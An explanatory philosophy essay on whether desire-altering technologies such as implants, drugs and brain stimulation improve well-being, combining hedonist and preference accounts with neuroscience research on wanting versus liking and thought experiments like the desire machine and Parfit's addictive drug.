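# Combining pleasure and preference accounts of well-being to judge technologies that change what people want

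## What are the two accounts, and why does changing desires create a circle?

In philosophy, well-being is how good a life is for the person living it. Two of the best-known accounts of well-being are hedonism and the preference account. According to hedonism, only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only displeasure is bad. According to the preference account, a life goes well for a person to the extent that it contains what that person wants. Drugs, brain implants, genetic changes and adaptive software complicate both accounts because they can alter what people want and sometimes what they enjoy. Someone whose wants have been changed this way may be entirely content afterwards, but it is hard to tell whether the technology improved their life or only changed the standard by which they judge it. A combined account, which is any account that gives both pleasure and preference a basic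 role, is one possible way to tell the difference.

### Well-being, pleasure and preference

In everyday speech, "well-being" mostly means health. Philosophers use the word more broadly and distinguish it from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that a donation to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. A life can also be useful to thousands of people even though the person living it is miserable. Accounts of well-being concern what is good for a person in itself, so they don't count money as a basic part of well-being, since it is good only for what it brings.

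Hedonists put only pleasure at that basic level. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its simplest modern form, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, and a life by the balance of pleasure over pain. Pleasure here covers much more than bodily sensation, and includes the enjoyment of reading Shakespeare or playing water polo. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it or anything that results from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user a lifetime of delightful but false experiences. Many people say they would refuse to use it.

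Someone who refuses the machine usually wants to write a great novel, not merely to have the experience of writing one. The preference account, also called the desire theory, counts that desire as satisfied only if the person actually writes the novel. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) states the account's simplest form, on which getting what we want is good for us in itself and wanting something that does not come about is bad for us. Most defenders add that satisfying a stronger desire benefits us more. They disagree about how to score a whole life. Some add up all the satisfactions and frustrations within it. Others rank possible lives by how much the person wants each one, using the person's global preferences, which are about a life as a whole or a large part of it. The two methods can give different answers, because a person may prefer a life that contains fewer satisfied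 desires.

People find the preference account attractive because it makes each person the final judge of how well her own life goes. The economist John Harsanyi called this idea "preference autonomy". The philosopher Peter Railton similarly argued that whatever is good for a person must connect with something she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Economists also had a practical reason to favour the account. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but people can rank their preferences. Economists could build those rankings into numerical "utility functions", as Brey (2012) explains in *Well-Being in Philosophy, Psychology and Economics*. Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou had still regarded desires as an indirect gauge of people's states of mind. Their successors dropped the states of mind and took the satisfaction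 of preferences to be well-being itself. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) observes that many philosophers and economists also assume that choices reliably reveal preferences. This assumption matters once a technology can alter preferences, because a person's later choices reveal only the new ones.

The preference account needs two distinctions to avoid absurd results. One is between intrinsic desires, for things wanted for their own sake, and instrumental desires, for things wanted as a means. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She cancels the trip, and it snows anyway. She got what she wanted, but it did her no good, so most defenders count only intrinsic desires. But satisfying some instrumental desires also seems to benefit people. A father may want to see top marks on his son's report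 card only as a means to something else, yet seeing them still seems good for him.

The other distinction is between a satisfied desire and a feeling of satisfaction. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives the usual definition, on which a preference that something be so is satisfied exactly when it is so. The person need not know or feel anything. Derek Parfit's example is a traveller who meets a sick stranger, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never learns that he did. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes the traveller's own life go better, which Parfit found implausible. Some defenders respond by requiring that the person be aware of getting what she wants. But on the usual definition, a drug that produces a warm sense of fulfilment satisfies no desire except any desire for that feeling.

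### Changing the world or changing the wish

If well-being depends on a match between what a person wants and how the world is, we can improve it by changing either the world or what the person wants. Suppose Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple. We could bring her an apple or make her prefer the banana. Zinke, who gives this example, notes that the aim of maximising satisfied preferences does not by itself favour bringing her the apple. Changing the preference looks grotesque when the stakes are higher, as it would if we tried to help a starving man by making him want to die.

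Yet changing a desire is often sensible. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, describes a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't change his height, and he would be much better off if he could come to want the height he has. Yu also describes a would-be violinist with no musical talent who would flourish as an engineer, and who seems to have some reason to cultivate a different ambition. Parents do something similar when they steer a tone-deaf teenager from pop stardom towards painting. A general ban on adjusting desires to circumstances would rule out many sensible changes like these.

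A motivational intervention is a drug, implant, genetic change or designed environment (including adaptive software) that alters what a person wants or enjoys. Growing older and getting married also change people's desires, but slowly, and nobody controls the result very closely. With a precise enough intervention, somebody could choose the new desire in advance, including one that the world already satisfies.

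### The circle

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the underlying difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set the standard. This difficulty also applies to motivational interventions.

1. Under a preference account, a person's own preferences are the measure of how good a life is for her.
2. A motivational intervention removes some of those preferences and puts others in their place.
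3. To judge whether it benefited her, one must compare her life with the intervention and her life without it, and the comparison needs a measure.
4. Her before-preferences, the ones she held before the intervention, could serve as the measure. But the intervention has removed them, so her new life would then answer to wishes she no longer has.
5. Her after-preferences, the ones she holds once it has taken effect, could serve instead. But the intervention produced them, so whoever designed it also settled the standard for judging it.
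6. Either way, the verdict rests on preferences that the intervention itself removed or produced, and the simple preference account contains nothing further that would settle which set to use.

Ines, an invented climber, wants above all to spend her life in the mountains. An implant replaces that wish with a strong and lasting wish to spend her days in an armchair. It has no side effects, and she can easily afford the armchair. The numbers below represent how strongly she favours each life as a whole, and negative numbers mean she is against it.

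| Preferences used as the measure | Life in the mountains | Life in the armchair |
|---|---|---|
| Before-preferences | +8 | −4 |
| After-preferences | −1 | +9 |

Judged by the preferences she had before the implant, it takes her from +8 to −4, a loss of 12. Judged by the preferences she has afterwards, it takes her from −1 to +9, a gain of 10. The facts about the mountains, the armchair and the implant are the same in both calculations.

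A natural compromise is to score each life by the preferences she would have while living it, which is close to what Bykvist recommends. The mountains then score 8 and the armchair 9, so the implant leaves her slightly better off. This assumes that scores on her old and new scales are comparable. Bykvist treats such comparisons as controversial and sets up his version of the problem without them. The compromise also lets the engineer determine whether the implant helps or harms her by choosing how strong the new wish is. A wish of strength 6 would have left her 2 points worse off, and one of strength 12 would have left her 4 points better off.

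Ines's own testimony is weak evidence that the change was good for her. A year later, she will say sincerely that she is glad of it, but the implant would have produced that answer even if the change had not benefited her.

Her case has the same structure as one of Bykvist's, in which a philosopher must choose between teaching in Oxford and living as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he takes up. In Bykvist's second example, the preferences shift the other way, so that a person will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. She would wish for the alternative in either case, so regret after a change is no more decisive than contentment. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, traces the problem to the structure of any account on which a person's attitudes determine what is good for her. On such an account, the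 attitudes set the standard, so there seems to be no basis for calling an attitude itself defective.

Hedonists can count Ines's pleasure in the same units before and after the operation, so they may hope to avoid the circle. But an implant might change what she enjoys as well as what she wants.

### Three questions that people run together

Most people immediately say that Ines's implant is a terrible idea. They could be judging whether she is better off with it, whether it would be rational for her to choose it, or whether anyone else may impose it on her.

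The table above covers only whether she is better off. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that this does not settle what it is rational for her to choose out of self-interest. His *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* addresses the charge that, on preference accounts, it makes no difference whether people get what they want or just change what they want. The central case is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long hoped to become an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will make her want to remain a pilot. Dorsey grants that she would be equally well off either way, but holds that she ought to take the tests because her reasons for acting come from the goods she actually values, not from her total well-being. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change...*, replies that if both futures are equally good for Faith,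 self-interest cannot favour one of them. Heathwood also suspects that a general dislike of mind-altering pills influences how people react to the story. The dispute is about how well-being bears on choice, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about how well each of Faith's possible lives goes. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, accordingly treat choosing when one's preferences might change as a problem for decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

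Whether others may impose a change is a moral question that no account of well-being settles alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can believe that certain lives are better for people whatever they themselves think, and still believe that nobody may interfere with anyone's life for their own good. Zinke makes a similar point about preference utilitarians, who believe that an action is right if it maximises the satisfaction of preferences overall. They might try to rule out the more alarming interventions by requiring that people satisfy existing preferences first, and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. Zinke doubts that preference satisfaction can justify this rule. Its support seems to come from concern for autonomy, meaning people's control over what they want. If that is right, horror at a surgeon who operates on Ines while she sleeps is good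 evidence that he wrongs her, but poor evidence that her new life is worse for her than the old one.

### What a combined account would have to achieve

A useful standard for judging motivational interventions must meet two demands. First, the intervention must not be able to change the standard, because the designer could then always secure a favourable verdict. Second, the standard must respect the person, in roughly the sense that Voorhoeve requires of a public measure of welfare in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. That requirement is that each person should, as far as is reasonable, be able to recognise in the measure the things she wants for herself, weighted as she would weight them.

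Either demand is easy to meet if one gives up the other. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit everyone, whether or not they want them. An implant can't change what is on the list, but the list may include goods that Ines doesn't care about. A pure preference account reflects what she wants, including any desires an engineer has installed.

Pleasure might provide the missing check. Neuroscientists have found that wanting a thing and enjoying it can vary separately, so if a technology increased only wanting, the preference and pleasure parts of a combined account would no longer match. But adding a second ingredient does not always break the circle. Bykvist points out that the circle returns for theorists who require a life to be both objectively worthwhile and endorsed by the person, if they let preferences break ties between equally worthwhile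 lives. They must still decide whether to use the earlier self's preferences or the later self's. The hardest case for a combination of pleasure and preference is an implant that makes Ines want the armchair and enjoy every hour she spends in it.

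## Can technology make people want what they do not enjoy?

Pleasure can serve as a check on an altered desire only if it is possible to want something without enjoying it. This has been shown in rats. Researchers have used light to make rats repeatedly climb over a barrier to reach a metal rod that gives them electric shocks. The human evidence is less clear. Most of it concerns addiction and the side effects of Parkinson's medicines, along with a few often-retold cases of patients who could stimulate their own brains by pressing a button.

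### How to tell wanting from liking

Neuroscientists who study reward distinguish "wanting", a motivational pull towards something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Cues tend to trigger this kind of wanting, which they call incentive salience. Robinson and Berridge (2024) note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, for instance, that flight attendants who smoke typically crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight. The two psychologists have argued since 1993 that addictive drugs make the wanting system oversensitive in vulnerable people without becoming any more pleasant.

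Animals can't report their pleasure, and how much they eat is a poor measure of it. A rat must approach food before eating it, so its intake depends on motivation as well as enjoyment, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains. Researchers therefore deliver tastes directly into the rat's mouth through a thin tube and film its face. Sweet tastes make rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter ones make them gape and shake their heads. Human infants, apes and monkeys react in similar ways. For *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026), researchers gave each rat a millilitre of weak sugar solution over one minute and scored the video frame by frame. These reactions may occur without felt pleasure, so hedonists, who care about the feeling, have to assume that the two usually go together.

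Berridge and colleagues found that rats made as many "liking" faces at sugar as usual when a drug blocked their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. They had expected fewer, because most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine was the source of pleasure. Even rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions reacted normally to sweetness in the mouth, although they never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no extra liking for it. Robinson and Berridge cite human experiments in which suppressing dopamine lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted a reward but not of how much they liked it. They also cite evidence that Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about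 getting one.

Pleasure seems to depend on much smaller patches of tissue. Researchers find these "hedonic hotspots" by injecting a droplet of a drug into one place and checking whether the rat then reacts more strongly to sugar. Each hotspot may measure only about a cubic millimetre in a rat, according to Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, and the hotspots work only together, so suppressing opioid signals in one cancels the extra pleasure from stimulating another. Murata and Berridge found a new hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, at the base of the forebrain. Three different drugs each increased "liking" when injected towards the middle of the tubercle. Nearer the side, none increased it and one slightly reduced it. The drugs produced no visible reaction until the rats were given sugar, so they amplified an existing pleasure rather than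 creating one.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, suggests that one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires may be that the circuit for liking is fragile, while the one for wanting is robust. If so, wanting is also easier to engineer. But liking can be engineered too. Drug droplets already make rats both want and enjoy sugar more, and an implant that did the same for Ines and her armchair would extend that effect to a new object.

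### The "pleasure electrodes"

The hope of producing pleasure by electrically stimulating the brain dates from the early 1950s. *On 'modified human agents'* recounts that James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had been when he stimulated its brain. He and Peter Milner then gave rats a lever that controlled the current, and in 1954 they reported that the animals pressed it vigorously. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will endure foot-shocks to receive stimulation of one nerve tract, the medial forebrain bundle, or press a lever for it for 24 hours or more until they collapse from exhaustion.

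Researchers called such sites pleasure centres. But pressing a lever, like eating, shows only that the animal is motivated. Berridge and a colleague later used electrodes to make rats eat voraciously, and found that the rats' facial reactions showed no increase in liking for the food.

The best-known human case is a 24-year-old man whom the psychiatrist Robert Heath called patient B-19. Heath was trying to cure his depression and end his attraction to other men, so the treatment was meant to change what he wanted. In one three-hour session, B-19 used an electrode to stimulate himself some 1,500 times, and he protested vigorously when the session ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Heath reported that the electrode gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)".

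Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, doubt that the stimulation gave B-19 pleasure. They point out that Heath never quoted him as saying it felt good. It aroused him sexually and made him want to press again, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced sex for him. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath wondered whether B-19 was simply bad at expressing his feelings. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath had already concluded from studies of two patients that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. B-19's case therefore can't settle much, because the only evidence that he felt pleasure is Heath's summary, and the evidence against it is mostly that no one recorded him expressing any.

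The second case is better documented. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. At home she sometimes stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She felt erotic sensations, again without orgasm, "often intermixed with an undercurrent of anxiety", and during a session in the clinic she became extremely thirsty. Stimulation also weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities while it lasted. Berridge and Kringelbach found thirst and anxiety in her account, but no distinct pleasure. That may go too far, since people often enjoy erotic sensations, but any enjoyment she felt was small compared with how much she stimulated herself.

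Brain stimulation does seem to please people in other cases. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who felt euphoria when doctors stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One laughed and said he "could do this all day". He also saw green pastures in his mind and said "I want to go there so bad", so the stimulation may have increased both wanting and liking. A 2026 review, *Rewiring reward in addiction*, mentions heroin-dependent patients who felt a heroin-like euphoria when stimulated during surgery. Button-pressing alone would not distinguish these patients from Portenoy's.

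### Rats that seek out a shock

The clearest separation of wanting from liking comes from optogenetics, in which a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons and a laser shining through an implanted fibre makes those neurons fire. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) reports an experiment that targeted the central amygdala, which contributes to both fear and appetite. The researchers put rats one at a time into a chamber with a rod sticking out of the wall. The laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, and touching the rod gave the rat a mild shock.

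Six control rats received a virus without the light-sensitive protein. They touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far from it as they could. Most kicked bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat. The sixteen stimulated rats touched it five times on average on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Between shocks they hovered over it, sniffing, and many chewed it.

The experimenters could also choose what the rats pursued. They offered another group both sugar and intravenous cocaine, and paired the laser with only one of them. Control rats chose the two about equally. By the fourth day, the stimulated rats took the laser-paired reward 87 per cent of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine. The experimenters' position is close to that of whoever designed Ines's implant.

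In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the rod experiment with more rats and asked which neurons were responsible. In 26 rats the laser activated every type of neuron in the central amygdala. In 19 it activated only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main kinds of dopamine receptor there. In smaller groups it activated neurons with D2 receptors (four rats) or neurons that release CRF, a messenger linked to stress (eight rats). Each daily session ended after twenty minutes or twenty shocks, whichever came first. Several rats reached the shock limit, so the averages probably understate the attraction.

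| Average per rat | All neuron types | D1 neurons only | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks per session, days 1–3 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Seconds spent kicking bedding at the rod, day 1 | 13 | 13 | 129 |
| Barrier crossings that ended in a shock, per session | 12.4 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

The rats in the D2 and CRF groups avoided the rod just as the controls did. For the barrier test, the researchers hid the rod behind a box as wide as the chamber. Seventeen rats from the first group in the table, thirteen from the second and eight controls took part. After each shock, an experimenter lifted the rat back to the safe side, and the stimulated rats climbed over the box again.

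On the fourth day, the researchers left the laser off but kept the rod electrified, and the rats lost most of their attraction to it almost at once. Rats in the all-neuron group took an average of 3.0 shocks and those in the D1 group took 2.1, which was no longer distinguishable from the controls. When the laser was back on the next day, the averages rose to 11.2 and 11.5. Three days of intense pursuit had therefore left the rats with almost no lasting attraction to the rod, whereas Ines's implant gives her a wish that lasts.

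Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser. They let rats earn the laser alone by poking their noses into a hole or touching a spout, and some did so hundreds of times a session. But seven of nineteen rats in the all-neuron group and four of sixteen in the D1 group would not work for the laser at all, though those same rats had taken about 14 shocks a session from the rod. Any rat could also have had the laser without a shock by sitting near the rod and not touching it, but none did. A dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock attracted stimulated rats no more than it attracted controls. The shock therefore seems to have added to the rod's appeal. Enjoyment of the laser may still explain part of the behaviour. In the D1 group, the rats that worked for the laser crossed the barrier about twice as often as those that didn't,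 and a comparison of nine rats with four could easily miss a real difference.

The evidence counts against the idea that the stimulation simply dulled the pain. The central amygdala does help to regulate pain, but the rats still flinched and jerked away when the rod shocked them, and they avoided it as soon as the laser was off. Warlow and colleagues also found that the same stimulation made rats freeze more at a tone that warned of an unavoidable shock to the feet. This also shows that the laser did not make rats want whatever was nearby, since in this setting it increased their fear.

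The effect is called "wanting what hurts", but it is uncertain whether the rats wanted the shock itself. Warlow and colleagues saw some of them hold a paw back from the rod for a moment, as if to avoid the shock, before touching it anyway. They concluded that "wanting what hurts" may differ from wanting to be hurt, because the rats were fascinated by the rod and the shock came with it. No one has measured a rat's enjoyment of a metal rod, because the test of facial reactions works only for tastes. Researchers have to infer that the rats did not enjoy it from their flinching and from their behaviour with the laser off. The inference is a good one, though Berridge's laboratory ran both experiments and also developed the theory they support.

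### Gambling and shopping as side effects

Nobody has put such a laser into a human being, but doctors have raised dopamine activity in many people. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine-producing cells, and drugs called dopamine agonists treat the resulting stiffness and tremor by acting directly on dopamine receptors. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. But according to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may feel strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. That figure is the upper end of the estimates and includes urges that never become a disorder.

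Some patients also begin to crave the medicine itself, usually L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. They take far more than the prescribed dose and may visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. They do not necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In a brain-imaging study of such patients that Robinson and Berridge cite, those in whom L-dopa released more dopamine reported wanting the drug more compulsively, but they did not report liking it more.

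These patients, like people with addictions generally, can still get pleasure from what they pursue. Robinson and Berridge describe a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more over the years, while their liking for it "remained high and stable". A combined account that tested only whether a person enjoys what she wants would therefore not identify these drinkers' desires as a problem. It would also need a test for whether her desire had grown while her enjoyment had not.

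### When less wanting is welcome

If desire can rise without a change in enjoyment, it should also be possible to lower desire without reducing enjoyment. For a person with an addiction, that could be a benefit with no downside. But lowering desire indiscriminately could be dangerous, since the rats without dopamine liked sugar as much as ever but would not have eaten without help.

Some surgeons have treated opioid addiction more locally, by destroying tissue in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to wanting that also contains one of the hedonic hotspots. *Rewiring reward in addiction* reports one series in which 42 of 78 patients were abstinent after four years, and about a quarter had neuropsychological side effects, most of them temporary. Other patients reported more appetite and a stronger sex drive after the operation, so it had evidently not weakened their desires in general.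 In a smaller series, more than half had relapsed after six months.

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, raise the question for far more people because they reduce appetite. Someone who eats less on such a drug may crave food less, enjoy it less, or both. As with rats, we can't tell which from how much she eats, so researchers have to ask trial participants about craving and enjoyment separately. The answers could change how we judge the drug. Relief from a nagging urge is a benefit on almost any account of well-being, but a hedonist would count less enjoyable meals as a loss even if the patient no longer cared about food.

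### Is a craving a preference?

A defender of the preference account could accept all these findings but reply that they concern the wrong kind of wanting. "Wanting" in quotation marks differs from everyday wanting and need not involve a conscious goal, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains. An ordinary desire is a desire for something to be the case, and *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with a craving that depends more on cues than on any considered objective. Writing the novel satisfies the would-be novelist's desire, but it is hard to say what would satisfy a rat's pull towards a rod, other than more contact with the rod.

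An experiment with cocaine users makes the reply more persuasive. They could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed more for the cocaine. Robinson and Berridge treat this as wanting without conscious desire, and few preference theorists would claim that each extra press made a user's life go better.

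Some neuroscientists also doubt that wanting and liking are as separate as the Michigan theory implies. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that a single specification of a reward in the brain explains both why an animal works for the reward and how the animal feels when it gets it. He calls the dissociation "apparent" and describes incentive salience as a kind of conditioned approach. The shock-rod results hold under either description, but if the rats' behaviour is conditioned approach, it is even less like the preferences of someone planning her life.

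Cravings in people rarely stay separate from their plans, which is a problem for this defence. The Parkinson's patient who goes from one neurologist to the next has a goal and a strategy for reaching it. Robinson and Berridge write that a motivational compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", so its effects appear in what people choose. An economist who observed only choices would have to record that the gambling patient had acquired a strong preference for gambling.

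The usual view that stronger desires count for more faces a similar difficulty. If a desire's strength is how much it motivates someone to act, a dopamine drug can multiply the apparent benefit of a bet without making the bet any more enjoyable. If strength is how much the person would favour the thing on reflection, the drug may not change it, but theorists then need a way to measure what people would favour on reflection without relying on what they do.

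Many people with addictions provide evidence of that kind because they sincerely want to quit. Their wish to be rid of the craving is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and it gives a preference theorist grounds to discount the craving without appealing to pleasure. Those grounds are available only if the technology has not changed the higher-order preference too. None of the lasers, electrodes or drugs described here has been shown to make a person endorse, on calm reflection, a life she does not enjoy. Ines's implant is supposed to give her a settled wish for such a life, one she would defend if asked, so a theorist could not dismiss it as a craving.

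## Would changing our desires to match the world make us better off?

On the simplest preference account, changing our desires to match the world would make us better off. Ines's implant gives her one settled wish that the world already satisfies. A technology that did the same for all her wishes would leave her with no unsatisfied wishes, and on this account that would be the best possible result. Hardly anyone believes this, so preference theorists have tried to revise the account without abandoning it.

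### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine* (2024), the philosopher Paul Forrester imagines a minor brain operation that makes a person want everything that happens. Her job, neighbours and weather stay the same, but she now approves of all of them. She has no frustrated desires and enjoys her life more. She also sees no reason to change anything, so she stops trying and slides into "a pitiable lethargy".

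Forrester designed the desire machine as the reverse of Nozick's experience machine. It changes people's desires to match the world as it is, instead of simulating a world that matches the desires they already have.

| | Experience machine | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user feel pleasure? | Yes | Yes |
| Does she actually get what she wants? | No | Yes |
| Hedonist's verdict | Enter | Enter |
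| Preference theorist's verdict | Stay out | Enter |

A preference theorist can reject the experience machine because a user who wants to write a novel never actually writes one. That reason doesn't apply to the desire machine, which changes the user's desires to match the world, so she does get everything she wants. A combined account that simply added pleasure to satisfied desire would also support using the desire machine.

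Forrester shows how a preference theorist could reach this recommendation by fairly sensible steps. People's desires change throughout their lives, and some changes seem better than others. If we judged each change by the person's earlier desires, almost every change would look like a mistake, including growing out of childhood ambitions. Suppose we judge by the later desires instead, and someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. Each desire is better than the other when judged by itself, so they tie. But she is much more likely to succeed at woodworking, which seems a good reason to choose that desire. If easily satisfied desires are better to have, desires that the world has already satisfied are better still, and it would be best to want everything that happens.

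Zinke describes a similar device, the "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the user passionately wants it to be even. A preference utilitarian who cared only about the total amount of preference satisfaction would have to connect everyone to the machine.

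Most people would strongly prefer that nobody tamper with their preferences, but this higher-order preference would not protect them from this, because, as Zinke points out, the machine could remove it first. If a person also has a preference about that preference, the machine could start there, or change all of them at once. The hardest preference to remove would be that nobody interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. Changing it would violate it, but that would be one frustrated preference against an enormous number of satisfied ones.

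### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, had already described a more modest intervention. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that makes her wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour, but she has ample supplies and always satisfies it at once. Neither the injection nor its after-effects are pleasant or painful, and she spends the rest of each day as she did before.

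The drug is a problem for what Parfit calls summative theories, which are preference theories that score a life by adding up its satisfactions and frustrations. Suppose the addict's desire for her injection each morning has a strength of 10, and her desire to be rid of the addiction has a strength of 2. On these theories, each day adds 8 points to her well-being and a year adds 2,920, but Parfit thinks she is in no way better off.

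A summative theorist might ignore the morning desires because the addict would prefer not to have them. Parfit rejects this because ignoring unwelcome desires would also imply that agony isn't bad for the person in it. Someone in agony very strongly wants to be out of that state, but she would also prefer not to have that desire, since in Parfit's view a state she didn't dislike wouldn't be painful. The same objection applies to anyone who discounts a craving merely because the person wishes it would go away.

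Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences. The addict preferred not to become addicted, and she now prefers to be cured. She took her morning desires into account when she formed those preferences, so there is no need to count them again. Parfit supports this approach with a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total. Parfit would globally prefer the fifty years, and he believes they would make the better life.

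Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends the summative approach against both examples. A life twice as long as the superb fifty-year life, with each year about 95 per cent as good, seems better than the original. Doubling the length again, with the same small drop in quality, seems better still. After ninety such steps, each year would be only about a hundredth as good as at the start, although every step looked like an improvement. Someone who accepts each step but still prefers the original fifty years has global preferences that contradict one another, and it is hard to see how they could measure her well-being.

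Heathwood also doubts that the drug case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when she is getting it, and still wants it at that moment. On Parfit's own account, a pleasure is an experience that a person wants while having it, so she must be enjoying the injection after all. In that case, her habit is much like the harmless habit of drinking coffee every morning. Her wish to be rid of it is like the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing might feel about innocent pleasures.

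The experiments on wanting and liking weaken this reply, since they suggest that a strong pull need not bring any pleasure. But a summative theorist can still say that a craving is the wrong kind of wanting. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting that is only a disposition to try to get something from genuine attraction to it. If only genuine attraction matters, the summative theorist can agree with Parfit about the drug and still add up desires. This distinction doesn't help with the desire machine, because its surgeon could install genuine attractions.

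Global preferences don't help with the machine either. They give the right answer about the drug only because the drug doesn't change them, so the addict opposes her addiction both before and after it begins. If the drug had also made her glad to be an addict, her later global preferences would have favored the addiction. Ines's implant works this way, since it changes what she wants from her life as a whole.

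In Heathwood's example, an eccentric billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city you find unappealing, where you will have friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop you longing for your old life. Your old life would have been fine, but the new one will satisfy far more of the desires you have while living it. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but would still turn down the offer. Heathwood doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because a rational person may have aims besides making her own life go as well as possible.

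Someone could defend the desire machine by accepting that it benefits people and explaining our horror at it as something other than a judgement about well-being. Forrester notes that some hedonists have defended the experience machine this way. The defence is consistent, but it gives up on using a preference account to identify a harmful motivational intervention.

This also matters for measuring well-being, because researchers and policymakers increasingly rely on surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Plant (2025) argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that the theory behind these surveys is an implausible type of desire theory. An implant like Ines's could raise a person's score on such a survey without doing them any good.

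### Sour grapes

People adjust their desires to their circumstances without surgery. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares that they are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone forms it in response to limited options. They worry especially about people who have lived with poverty or oppression for so long that they no longer want anything better.

On a simple preference account, the fox has solved his problem. The social theorist Jon Elster thought the fox had lost some of his autonomy, because his new preference arose unconsciously and only in response to the grapes being out of reach. Elster contrasted this self-deception with "character planning", in which a person deliberately sets out to change what she wants, as the man who can't grow taller does when he works at accepting his height.

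Colburn (2011) agrees that unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy but finds Elster's explanation incomplete. Colburn argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because the cause of an adaptive preference must stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted that he does so only because he can't reach them.

These tests identify something wrong with how the fox's desires changed, but they don't rule out the desire machine. Suppose a woman reads about the operation, understands what it does and signs a consent form. She planned the change in her desires and knows what caused it. By Elster's standard, her change is less objectionable than the fox's, even though it is far greater.

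The philosopher Richard Arneson raised this problem with an imaginary pill that would replace his attachments with desires he could satisfy more fully. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay about the case, points out that the pill would not deceive him about anything in his life. By assumption, it would also leave him better off on every general measure of subjective well-being. If subjective well-being is all that matters for him, he should take it. Faith, Dorsey's Air Force pilot, faces a similar choice, except that her pill would leave her no better off.

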